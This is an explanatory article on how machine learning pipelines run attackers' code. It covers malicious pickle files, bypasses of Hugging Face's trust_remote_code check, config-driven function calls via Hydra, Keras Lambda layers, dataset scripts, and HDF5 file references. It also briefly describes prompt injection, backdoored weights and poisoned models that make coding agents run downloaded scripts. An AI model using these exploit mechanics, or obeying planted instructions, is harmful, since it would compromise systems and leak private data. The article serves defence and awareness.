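# Remote code injection through machine learning pipelines, and how it leads to data leaks and system failure

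## What does it mean to inject code into a machine learning pipeline?

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a trained model and then runs that model on new inputs. Code injection means getting a computer system to execute instructions supplied as input where its owners expected only data, such as a table of numbers or a line of text. Pipelines take in datasets, models, software packages and network requests from outside. Much of this material can contain instructions, and some of it, such as software packages, must. An attacker whose instructions run inside a pipeline may be able to copy private data, steal passwords, corrupt models or shut down the service.

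### The stages of a pipeline

A hypothetical hospital wants a tool to summarise patient notes for its staff. Training a language model from scratch would cost too much, so the hospital's data scientists download one from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. They write their programs with free public packages and keep their files in a shared store that several departments can write to. They rent computing power from a cloud company using a token, a long secret string that works much like a password.

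The work starts with collecting data. The hospital exports several years of notes from its records system and adds a public dataset of medical questions, written by strangers, to test the model on. Large developers collect from many more sources, and sometimes they can't be certain what they will get. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, points out that some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains behind those addresses and change what they serve.

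Next, a worker prepares the data. A worker is a process or container that carries out one pipeline task, and a container is a packaged environment partly isolated from the rest of the machine. The worker converts the files to a common format, removes names and sets some examples aside for testing. It also needs packages that can open the files, and sometimes a script or settings file from the dataset's publisher.

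Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. The downloaded model enters the pipeline at this stage, along with any code that came with it and many more packages. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, so that a crash does not erase a week's work. Saving requires serialization, which turns objects in memory into bytes on a disk. Little comes in from outside during saving, but the choice of file format matters later because Python's built-in format, pickle, produces files that are themselves small programs.

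Finished checkpoints are kept in a plain file store, like the hospital's, or in a model registry, which JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) describes as version control for models. Either one accepts whatever people with write access upload. Loading a checkpoint reverses the saving step through deserialization, in which a program reads the bytes and rebuilds the model in memory. In the last step, serving, a server program keeps the loaded model running and answers requests over the network. At the hospital, these requests come from staff who paste in notes or attach documents.

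*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists nine stages, including planning and monitoring, and draws them as a loop in which new data triggers new training. JFrog, a software security company, compares this process to a nightly software build. Pipeline code detects a changed dataset, trains a model, evaluates it and, if it passes, puts it into production. Adding a file to the right folder can therefore start hours of computation with nobody watching.

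At each stage the hospital takes something on trust, and at each stage an intruder would find something worth having.

| Stage | What the hospital takes on trust | What an intruder would find |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Exports from the records system; a public dataset that strangers wrote | Full patient notes, with names; a password for the records system |
| Preparing it | The dataset's script and settings; packages that open its files | Raw and cleaned notes; permission to write to the shared store |
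| Training | The downloaded model, the code that came with it, dozens of packages | Cleaned notes; the cloud token; expensive processors |
| Saving checkpoints | The training program and the file format it writes | New weights, before anyone has tested them |
| Storing | Everyone with permission to write to the store | Every version of the model, with the datasets beside them |
| Loading | Whatever file has the expected name | The permissions of the account that runs the server |
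| Serving | Requests from the hospital network | Live notes and questions from staff |

### Input that becomes instructions

MITRE's *CWE-94*, the entry for code injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, puts the fault in programs that build code out of outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. One of its examples is a Python program that adds up numbers. A shortened version looks like this:

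```python
numbers = eval(input("Enter numbers separated by commas: "))
print(sum(numbers))
```

MITRE gives the example of a program that adds up numbers typed by the user. If the user types `1,2,3`, the program prints 6. If the user types `print("hello")`, it prints hello, because `eval` runs whatever text it receives as Python. The program then crashes because it has no numbers to add, but the user's code has already run. MITRE fixes this by removing `eval` and converting each piece of the text to an integer, so that `print("hello")` is treated as an invalid number.

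In most pipeline attacks, the input is a model file or a dataset rather than text typed at a prompt. The counterpart of `eval` is inside a loading function that a data scientist calls without having read its source. MITRE's definition is slightly narrow for some of these cases because it describes software that builds code out of input, while some loaders are designed to run a script shipped with the model. The wider sense of code injection covers both kinds of software.

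The distinction still matters for repairs. JFrog separates implementation flaws, which get a patch and a CVE (the public identifier of a software flaw), from inherent ones, where the format or tool executes code by design. The inherent ones won't be patched, so avoiding them depends on users knowing about them.

The result is remote code execution (RCE), in which someone runs code of their choice on a machine they can reach only from outside. Code injection is a common way to achieve this, but an attacker can also use a stolen password. Despite the word "remote", the attacker may never connect to the hospital's network. They may instead publish a file that an employee downloads onto it.

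### Whose permissions the code has

An operating system runs every process under an account, and the account's permissions determine which files the process can open and which machines it can contact. The system does not distinguish between the program's own instructions and instructions loaded from a file. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that code hidden in a model therefore runs with the same privileges as any other local Python process.

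The training process can open every patient note, because it trains on them, and it also has the cloud token. The stranger who wrote the malicious file has no hospital account and could not open the notes directly, but once their code runs inside that process, it has the same access. MITRE lists gaining access this way among the usual consequences of code injection, and adds that the actions of injected code often leave no log entry.

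The same rule also limits what injected code can do. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) defines the threat from malicious models as control over the host system within the privileges of the user who runs the model, so an attacker needs a further flaw to exceed those privileges. How much this limit helps depends on how well the owners have isolated the parts of their system. In 2024, JFrog researchers uploaded malicious models to two serving platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, and easily ran code inside the container on both. On KServe, they could not reach other models or datasets without also breaking out of the container. Seldon Core kept all its models in one container, so code from one model could copy or alter the others.

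### Poisoned data and planted prompts

Data poisoning and model poisoning sound similar to code injection but work differently. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates part of the training data to change what the model learns. For example, someone might add notes to the hospital's collection that pair a common drug with the wrong dose. The model would learn the wrong dose, which could be very dangerous, but the training program would still work as its developers intended, without running any code from the attacker. Model poisoning has a similar effect but alters the weights directly.

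Prompt injection attacks a model that has already been trained. Vassilev and colleagues define it as exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. For example, a referral letter might contain a sentence instructing the reader to leave out allergies. The hospital's model receives the letter and its own instructions as one stretch of text, so it might follow that sentence and produce an incorrect summary, although the server has again executed no new code.

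Either attack can lead to code execution if downstream software runs what the model writes. MITRE's entry includes a case much like the adding-up program. A mathematics component in a framework for language models turned users' questions into Python expressions and ran them, so a suitably worded question could run an attacker's code. Agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, give attackers considerably more opportunities. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes three uploaded models rigged so that a coding agent with command-line access would download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Tampered weights can have a similar effect. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the security company CertiK demonstrated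 a backdoor that triggers an agent's tool calls only on particular hardware.

Insecure code can also enter more slowly, through people. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoned coding models that suggest insecure code, which does its harm once a developer accepts it. The hospital's summariser only puts text on a screen, so poisoning or prompt injection would do no more than give the staff bad summaries. If the hospital later lets the model write and run database queries, either attack could also make it run harmful ones.

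### Why these pipelines are easy to attack

Models often need code to work. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers that a settings file could describe, but newer designs have parts that no standard library includes, and their weights are useless without the Python code that applies them. Siddiq and colleagues note that without this code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. They analysed around 45,000 repositories containing such code across five model-sharing platforms. Much of the code is legitimate, so refusing all of it would make some legitimate models unusable. There is also too much of it for anyone to read it all first. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, and by late November ThreatRoundup put the number of public model repositories there at 3.27 million. Some datasets also come with scripts, although JFrog found far fewer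 dataset libraries that run code automatically than model formats that do.

The tools are a separate weakness, because many of them came from research groups where everyone on the network was a colleague and the tools were meant to run other people's code. JFrog found in 2024 that anyone who could reach a default installation of Seldon Core, MLRun or Metaflow over the network could run code on it without a password. The developers of Ray, a framework for running Python code across many machines, disputed a CVE about the same kind of gap. Their documentation says that Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". JFrog calls that requirement unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree, since attackers had by then exploited the gap on thousands of servers.

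OpenSSF reports from a 2024 survey that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security on average than ordinary software developers do, which adds to the risk. Machine learning platforms are also young. JFrog counted 38 critical or high-severity CVEs in two years for MLflow, a popular model registry, far more than for Jenkins, an older tool that automates software builds. Such counts depend partly on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities.

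Injected code may also gain access to the data and credentials that the workers hold. Training data is often sensitive, and organisations tend to keep it in one place so that training programs can fetch it quickly, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency published jointly with other countries' agencies in March 2026. The programs that fetch it need credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that give access to other systems. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers stole such credentials through a flaw in MLflow, which let them send requests through the server to internal addresses. The attack involved no injected code, but it shows what such a server can reach, and code running on the server itself would have at least as much access.

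### Where an attacker can stand

A stranger with a free account is the attacker in the weakest position. Anyone can upload a model at no cost, but getting someone to load it is harder. In November 2026, a new account published a fake version of a well-known small model whose files stole credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all the repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no real victim. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attack that takes more patience, in which the attacker copies a good model, changes its code and presents the copy as an improvement.

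An attacker who hijacks a trusted account avoids this difficulty, because the malicious version appears in a repository that people already use, under a name they know, with its existing download count and verified badge. Siddiq and colleagues expect that users would then be more willing to turn on the setting that lets a model's own code run. The hospital's data scientists could check the publisher carefully in March and still download a malicious version in April.

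An attacker can also tamper with the file between the publisher and the user. Organisations often download files through mirrors and proxies, and keep local copies in a cache to save time. If an attacker alters the cached copy, every later load from it uses the altered file, even on a machine with no internet connection, while the original on the public site remains unchanged.

Attackers can also inject code without a file, through an open port, which is a numbered network address where a program listens for requests. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, of which 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The finding comes from a vendor of privacy software, and an exposed endpoint will not necessarily run a visitor's code. Closing the port to the internet does not always prevent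 an attack. *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (SC Media, 2026) describes a flaw, under active attack in August 2026, that could let a malicious website reach a copy of Ray on a developer's own machine through the developer's browser.

The last type of attacker is an insider, who at the hospital could be anyone in the departments that share the file store. An insider can replace a checkpoint and wait for the server to load it. JFrog notes that on a dedicated serving platform, uploading a new model almost always requires fewer privileges than editing an existing one, and uploading one is enough to run code.

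Outsiders can effectively become insiders once their code runs. When a hospital loads a stranger's model and the code in it runs, the stranger has a process on the hospital's network, and tools that assume the network is trusted will accept its requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar incident in July 2026, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's workers and the intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

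## How can loading a model run a stranger's code?

The hospital's data scientists load their downloaded model with a single line of Python. That line may run code from the weights file, from Python scripts the publisher included, or from a configuration file that appears to contain only settings. The hospital's own checkpoints are no safer if an attacker can write to their folder.

### Pickle files are programs

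Python objects can contain other objects, including some from classes that pickle's developers didn't know about, so no fixed table of fields could describe them all. Pickle instead saves an object as a short program that rebuilds it, and loading the file runs that program.

*Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the interpreter that runs these programs. It reads one instruction at a time and keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where the last value added is the first removed. Most instructions are simple, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering the top few values into a list. The programs can't loop or jump, so these simple instructions alone could do very little harm.

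Two other instructions let a pickle call ordinary Python code outside the interpreter. `GLOBAL` imports a module and puts a function or class from it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. By default, pickle does not restrict which function `REDUCE` calls. An attacker can name `exec`, which is like `eval` but runs whole programs, and supply a program of any length as the argument, including one with loops.

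`GLOBAL` can be dangerous even without `REDUCE`, because Python runs a module's code when it imports the module. The harmful module would already have to be on the victim's machine, though, so `REDUCE` is usually more useful to an attacker. Hugging Face's user guide *Pickle Scanning* also warns about `STACK_GLOBAL`, a newer form of `GLOBAL` that takes names from the stack.

### A pickle that prints a word

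The author of a class can control how pickle saves its objects by writing a method named `__reduce__`. The method returns a function and some arguments, and pickle then writes instructions that will call the function with those arguments at loading time. An honest author returns a function that rebuilds the object. This one returns `print`:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
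        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
result = pickle.loads(data)
```

The line with `dumps` serializes a greeting, and the line with `loads` deserializes it, which prints hello. The saved bytes contain only the name of the `print` function and the word "hello", so they would also work on a machine without the `Greeting` class. The table traces the instructions in an older, more readable version of the format and leaves out the header and some bookkeeping.

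| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| `BINUNICODE hello` | Adds the word | `print`, `"hello"` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the word up as a set of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `print("hello")`, and the word appears on the screen | `None` |
| `STOP` | Hands the top value to the caller | empty |

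The variable `result` ends up as `None`, Python's placeholder for a missing value, because `print` has nothing to return. A programmer could then check whether `result` is a model, but the check would come too late to stop `print` from running. The interpreter called `print` at the fourth instruction, and the programmer's own code resumed only after the fifth.

Pickle's interpreter also carries out instructions as it reads them, without first checking that the whole file is valid, as a researcher from the security company ReversingLabs explains in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. If the greeting file were cut off just after `REDUCE`, loading it would print hello and then end in an error message.

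A real attacker would probably leave the original model in place and add one call to the many already there, so that the victim still gets a working model. Harmless pickles need such calls too. Slides from Black Hat (2024), a security conference, show the instructions in a small pickle that holds a word list, including a `GLOBAL` for `OrderedDict`, one of Python's dictionary types, and then a `REDUCE` to create one. A loader that banned these instructions would reject a lot of ordinary models, but if it allows them, it has to tell safe functions from dangerous ones.

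All of this is public knowledge. *Subclassing Unpicklers*, a page from an old edition of the Python manual, advised programmers to be "really careful about the source of the strings your application unpickles".

### Why PyTorch uses pickle anyway

PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, made pickle its official format in 2018, according to Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025). *The Art of Hide and Seek* gives two practical reasons for the choice: pickle files are compact, and pickle can save a complicated object, with its data and its links to the methods that act on it, without extra work from the programmer. That suits a checkpoint, which has to hold the training state as well as the weights. Developers knew the risk well and accepted it. That was fairly reasonable when researchers were loading files they had saved themselves, but much less so once millions of people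 started loading files from strangers.

Liu and colleagues traced the official loading functions of popular frameworks through their source code and found routes that eventually call pickle in NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. They built working attacks for 22 of these routes. Each route unpacks or decodes the file before pickle reads it, so a user may not know that the file contains a pickle. For example, the usual PyTorch file is a container with a pickle inside, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. PyTorch now loads only weights by default, which blocks the simple attack above, but older versions and older code remain in use.

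Other languages have the same problem. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes a flaw in H2O, a machine learning platform written in Java (CVE-2024-6960). H2O used Java's built-in deserialization to read the training settings stored in a model, so an attacker could run code by putting malicious settings in a model and getting someone to import it. JFrog names no fixed version.

### Repositories that ship Python files

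A model with an unusual design comes with its own Python code, which needs no trick to run because the library is supposed to run it. Hugging Face publishes two libraries that do this: transformers, mostly for language models, and diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. Both have a function, `from_pretrained`, that downloads a repository and returns a ready-to-use model.

The repository's configuration file specifies where the library can find the code. In transformers, an entry named `auto_map` can point to Python files in the repository. The library imports these files, which executes them, before it reads the weights. ThreatRoundup reports that the credential thief of November 2026 used this entry. The second model from the same account contained no weights.

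The safeguard is a setting named `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. If someone loads a repository with custom code while the setting is off, the library stops and shows an error with the file's name, a link to it, and a note that the user can pass `trust_remote_code=True` to continue (Zaban and Shani, 2026, *FaceHugger*). The user is supposed to read the code before doing so.

Once the setting is on, the library runs the model's code without inspecting or confining it. The permission covers every version of that code unless the user also specifies a revision. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, found that the version could change even during a single load. In some cases transformers fetched the configuration first and then the newest version of the code, so a publisher could swap in malicious code between the two requests and restore the original afterwards.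 The library printed a warning about the new files but still ran them.

### How code got past the setting

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off was supposed to block all such code, and many organisations required their staff to leave it off. In 2026 researchers published several ways to bypass this protection. The table lists them along with the version problem just described.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Status |
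|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372, transformers | A victim with version 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and the optional kernels package, who loads the attacker's model | Hugging Face fixed it in 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44827, diffusers | A victim who loads the attacker's repository | Hugging Face fixed it in 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-45804, diffusers | Control of a repository with many downloads, a victim without a local copy, and good timing | Same fix |
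| CVE-2026-44513, diffusers | A victim who names the attacker's repository as a source of extra code, or who loads a local copy with code in it | Same fix |
| Version switch in transformers, no CVE number | Control of a repository whose code the victim has agreed to run, and good timing | Hugging Face acknowledged it; Zaban and Shani name no fixed version |
| CVE-2026-80047, transformers | A victim with version 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 who loads the attacker's repository | No patch as of 1 September 2026 |

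Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the first of these flaws. When the transformers library read a model's configuration, it copied nearly every entry onto an internal settings object, with no list of permitted entries. One of these settings selects the code that computes attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. The library could also download faster versions of this code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the setting looked like the name of a repository, the library downloaded the Python package there and imported it. An attacker could put the name of their own repository in the configuration, and a victim's machine would download and run the package. The check on `trust_remote_code` covered the model's code but not kernels.

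The developers had evidently seen part of the danger, because the library removed the internal setting when it saved a configuration. But the danger came from loading a configuration, and at that step the library only overwrote a public setting with nearly the same name and left the internal one unchanged.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions over 27 weeks. The attack also needed the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than one per cent as many, so the larger figure overstates how many machines were exposed. Pluto Security replies that the machines with kernels installed are the valuable ones, with expensive processors and cloud credentials. That may well be true, but it doesn't change how many machines were exposed.

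Hugging Face released the fix ten days after the first report. Transformers now ignores the internal setting in downloaded configurations and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside an official collection. However, the release notes mentioned the flaw in only one line, with no severity rating or CVE. The CVE appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

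Diffusers checked a model's configuration for custom code at one point and loaded the code later. One function fetched the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded the remaining files. `from_pretrained` then read the configuration again from disk and imported whatever code it found, without a second check. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of flaws, describes the same flaw. An attacker only had to make the second read find code that the first had missed.

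The simplest way past the check was to put a file named `None.py` in the repository. If the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, the pipeline's name was `None`. The loader converted this to text, added `.py`, and looked for a file with that name in the repository. The check did not look for this file, so it treated the repository as free of custom code, and the loader then ran the file. The attacker didn't need to change the configuration, so the victim would see nothing unusual there.

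The timing flaw depended on a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the check and the download of the remaining files. An attacker who changed the configuration during this gap could add unchecked code. The attacker couldn't time the change for a particular victim, but could catch victims by chance if the repository was popular. If a model had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, there would be a little over one per second, so roughly one change in three, made at random moments, would catch a victim. The attacker could reverse the change and try again. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) notes a proof of concept for this flaw but no attacks.

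The three variants in CVE-2026-44513 were harder to exploit. In one, the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline code from another, and the library searched the wrong repository for the code. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so the library skipped the download function and the check inside it. Two of the three required the victim to type in the name of the attacker's repository. CVE-2026-44513 still has the same CVSS score, 8.8, as the file name flaw, which required only an ordinary load.

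Version 0.38.0 of diffusers moves the check to the point where the library imports code, which is a better place because every route has to pass through there.

The unpatched flaw is milder. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates flaw reporting, describes a function in transformers that saved a repository's Python file before asking the user for consent. The library still didn't run the file without permission, but if the user refused, the stranger's code stayed in their cache, where a later load of a trusted model might conceivably use it.

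### Settings that name a function

Loading a model can run an attacker's code even when the weights are in a harmless format and the repository contains no Python files. In January 2026 Unit 42 reported how this happened in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, for building speech, language and other models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

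All three relied on Hydra, a library that Meta maintains. Hydra builds Python objects from configuration files, which is convenient for models with hundreds of settings. An entry named `_target_` gives the class to build, and further entries give its arguments. The three libraries used this to create parts of a model from their own classes. But Hydra's `instantiate` function accepts the name of any function as well as any class, and calls it:

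```yaml
_target_: builtins.print
_args_: ["hello"]
```

If a program passes these two lines to `instantiate`, it prints hello. Like the pickle in the earlier example, the lines name a function and supply an argument. But they look like settings, and most people would not expect a settings file to run code.

A NeMo model is an archive that contains a settings file and a weights file. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, before it started to build the model. When the archive held a PyTorch weights file, PyTorch's list of permitted functions should have blocked malicious code in the pickle, but the settings file, which is plain text, had no such protection. Unit 42 believes the flaw had existed since at least 2020, and counted more than 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face.

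Uni2TS is a clearer example because it works only with safetensors, a format that stores nothing but arrays of numbers and a plain description of them. Its settings were in a separate file, `config.json`. Hugging Face's code normally handles this file safely because it accepts only simple values and passes them to a fixed set of classes. But it also lets a library's developers add a function to process particular settings first, and the Uni2TS developers added one that called Hydra.

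FlexTok could even read its settings from the description inside the safetensors file. It sensibly decoded them with a Python function that understands lists and numbers but cannot execute code, and then passed the result to Hydra.

In both cases safetensors worked as intended, and reading the file ran no code. The code ran afterwards, when another part of the program treated a piece of text as the name of a function to call. If the hospital had required safetensors for every download, a malicious Uni2TS model would have met this requirement and still run the attacker's code. The rule would have to cover the software that reads the settings, which is much harder to check than a file extension.

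To exploit any of the three libraries, an attacker had to publish a modified model and get someone to load it with a vulnerable version. NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304), Salesforce fixed Uni2TS on 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584), and FlexTok's developers fixed their code in June 2025. Each library now checks the requested function or class against a list of permitted ones. NeMo also checks which function or class the name refers to, because a name that begins inside a permitted package can refer to a function from outside it. NeMo users need a later version than 2.3.2, since a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists further code execution flaws that NVIDIA fixed in 2.6.1.

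Hydra's developers have added a warning to their documentation and written a list of forbidden functions. Unit 42 found the list easy to evade, and no Hydra release included it as of January 2026. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, though many may use it safely. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had seen no attacks using the three flaws.

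Settings can also become code without Hydra. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a transformers tool that converts checkpoints of SEW, a family of speech models. The tool executed a string from the checkpoint as Python. The victim had to convert a malicious checkpoint, which is much rarer than loading one. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports flaws, published this one in December 2025 as a zero-day, meaning no fix was available.

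### Functions stored in Keras layers

Keras, a framework for building neural networks out of ready-made layers, has a layer type designed to store code. This type, the Lambda layer, applies a function that the model's author wrote, such as one that rescales an image's brightness. Other computers don't have this function, so Keras saves a compiled copy in the model. The function runs when someone loads and uses the model, and it may run earlier, while Keras is still assembling the layers. An attacker only has to write a function that also does something harmful.

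This is a feature, so there is no patch to remove it. Current versions of Keras block Lambda layers by default when loading files in the newer `.keras` format, but the user can override this, much as with `trust_remote_code`. Liu and colleagues found that Keras models can also contain a pickle, so avoiding Lambda layers doesn't make an unknown model safe.

### Files that the pipeline saved itself

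A pipeline also loads files it saved itself, and people tend to trust these more than downloads. Suppose the hospital runs its pipeline with ZenML, a framework in which each step saves its results to a shared store and the next step loads them. ZenML's documentation page *Materializers* lists separate saving methods for common types of data, such as plain text formats for tables and numbers. For anything else, there is a general method based on cloudpickle, an extension of pickle that can save nearly any Python object. The page advises against using this method in production because a different version of Python can't load the files, but it doesn't mention security.

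According to the CVE Program's *ZenML 0.94.6 Remote Code Execution via CloudpickleMaterializer* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-68772, anyone who could write to the store could replace a saved object with a malicious pickle. Its code would run as soon as a user or another step loaded the object. At the hospital, a clerk in any department that shares the store could plant such a pickle and gain the training step's permissions when that step loaded it. The record listed no known exploitation as of 8 August 2026.

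ZenML's fix uses a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. According to *Server & SDK* (2026), ZenML's changelog, the framework now stores a hash when it saves an object in this way and compares it with the file before loading. ZenML added this check in version 0.96.3, on 7 August 2026. The CVE record lists only versions up to 0.94.6 as affected, but the changelog lists five releases between 0.95.0 and 0.96.2 that also lack the check. Anyone who stopped at one of those because of the CVE record probably needs to upgrade again.

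The hash exposes a swapped file as long as the attacker can't replace the hash too, and the changelog doesn't specify where ZenML stores it. The hash doesn't protect against a step the attacker already controls, because that step would save a malicious object with a valid hash. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-28424* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described code execution through the same loading function in March 2024, more than two years before the hash check.

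Checkpoints are another kind of file that people trust because a training program wrote them. Transformers4Rec is an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. One of its functions restores a training run from a checkpoint so that training can resume or the model can be deployed. Girnus (2025) reports in *CVE-2025-23298* that this function called PyTorch's ordinary loading function with no safety options. Girnus built a checkpoint containing a malicious object, whose command ran before any weights had loaded.

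The attacker needed to get the function to load such a checkpoint, either by sharing it as a useful model or by replacing a file in a store. In production the loading process often has high privileges, so the command could take full control of the machine. A user's exposure probably also depended on their version of PyTorch, since recent versions load only weights by default. NVIDIA published its advisory in August 2025, and the fixed library deserializes only approved classes. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23298* (2025) lists every version without that change as affected.

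It is debatable whether a case like this should count as a flaw in the library. JFrog's rule that behaviour inherent in a format needs no CVE seems right for a function meant to load any pickle. The rule is less convincing for Transformers4Rec, where NVIDIA did find something to fix. Restoring a training run requires only a limited set of known classes, so there was never a good reason for the function to accept others.

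## How can a dataset run code on the machine that reads it?

The hospital's data scientists also downloaded a public dataset of medical questions to test their model. Besides the table of questions and answers they expect, a dataset can include a Python script that fetches the rows, settings that determine which files the software opens, templates that the software fills in, and data files that refer to other files. Some of these can run a stranger's code on the worker that prepares the data. Others run no code but can make the worker read its private files and pass them on.

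### Datasets that come with a script

Publishers store data in many ways, from a single spreadsheet to thousands of text files in an archive on a university website. Hugging Face's `datasets` library used to handle this by letting publishers include a Python script that downloaded the original files and turned them into rows. Anyone who loaded such a dataset ran the script, which carried much the same risk as running a model's custom code.

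Hugging Face took this risk too, because its own machines had to run the script to produce the preview its website shows for each dataset. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company explained that it had disabled previews for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it".

Version 4.0.0 of the library removed support for scripts. This goes further than Hugging Face's approach to models, where users can still turn custom code on. It was also easier, because a publisher can run the script once and upload the finished table. Older datasets that still depend on scripts no longer load in the new version. In another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user gets an error when loading a well-known collection of labelled news text. One suggested solution is to use a copy in a plain format, which is safe enough. The other is to go back to version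 3.6.0 or earlier, which brings back the old risk because it still runs scripts.

Without a script, the publisher describes the dataset in a configuration that gives the file names, the format and any special options. A general-purpose loader reads the configuration and calls a library that handles the format. The publisher can no longer supply a program, but can still influence which library opens the files and with what options. Some of these libraries are decades old and have features that few users know about.

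### Data files that refer to other files

HDF5 is a file format for large arrays of scientific data. Its external raw storage feature lets an HDF5 file describe an array whose bytes are in a different file. A laboratory might use this to describe a huge instrument recording without copying it. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* dates the feature to the format's first release in November 1998.

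Suppose a stranger publishes an HDF5 file with one array and sets the location of the array's bytes to the path of a file found on most Linux machines. The stranger doesn't have that file, only its usual path. When the hospital's worker opens the dataset, the HDF5 library opens the hospital's own file at that path with the worker's permissions and returns its contents as the array. Anyone who can see the rows can then read the hospital's file.

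This might do little harm at the hospital, because the rows would go into the shared store, where the stranger couldn't see them. But a public service that displays the rows of any uploaded dataset would show the stranger the file's contents. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access to something private uses that access for someone who has none.

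This can also happen without HDF5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's `datasets` library, in versions up to 5.0.0. Some datasets include a list of file names, for example to match each image with its caption. The library didn't check that the listed files were inside the dataset's folder, so an attacker could list a private file elsewhere on the user's machine. When the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to Hugging Face, the library embedded that file in the output. A user who published a cleaned-up copy of the dataset could therefore publish their own private file with it.

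The HDF Group, which maintains the format, objects to calling external storage a vulnerability. It argues that the library behaved as documented and that the fault lies with any service that opens strangers' files while holding secrets. The group is right that the service needs fixing, since no library update would have removed the secrets from it. But most people don't expect a data file to refer to private files on their machine, and a default from 1998 is a poor fit for websites that accept uploads from anyone. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, accepts much of this and recommends that services refuse external storage unless they need it. Heber advises the same caution with HDF5's links to other files and with plugins, which are compiled code that the library can load. The group is also considering a restricted mode for untrusted files and, according to its *HDF5 and the Hugging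 Face incident*, is still asking users what the mode should block.

### Templates that calculate

A template is a piece of text with gaps, and a template engine is a program that fills them in. Jinja2, a popular engine for Python, marks each gap with double braces. The hospital could write `Dear {{ name }}` at the top of a letter, and Jinja2 would insert each patient's name. A gap can also contain an expression, which Jinja2 evaluates:

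```python
from jinja2 import Template

print(Template("part-{{ 7 * 6 }}.csv").render())
```

This prints `part-42.csv` because the machine that processed the text calculated a sum that the writer had put in it. Template injection means placing an expression in text that a template engine then evaluates as code.

Multiplication is harmless, but Jinja2 expressions can also look up the properties of Python objects and call their functions. Python objects are so interconnected that someone writing a template can start from almost any of them and reach functions that run operating system commands. Unless the engine blocks this, that person has roughly as much power as someone whose text is passed to `eval`.

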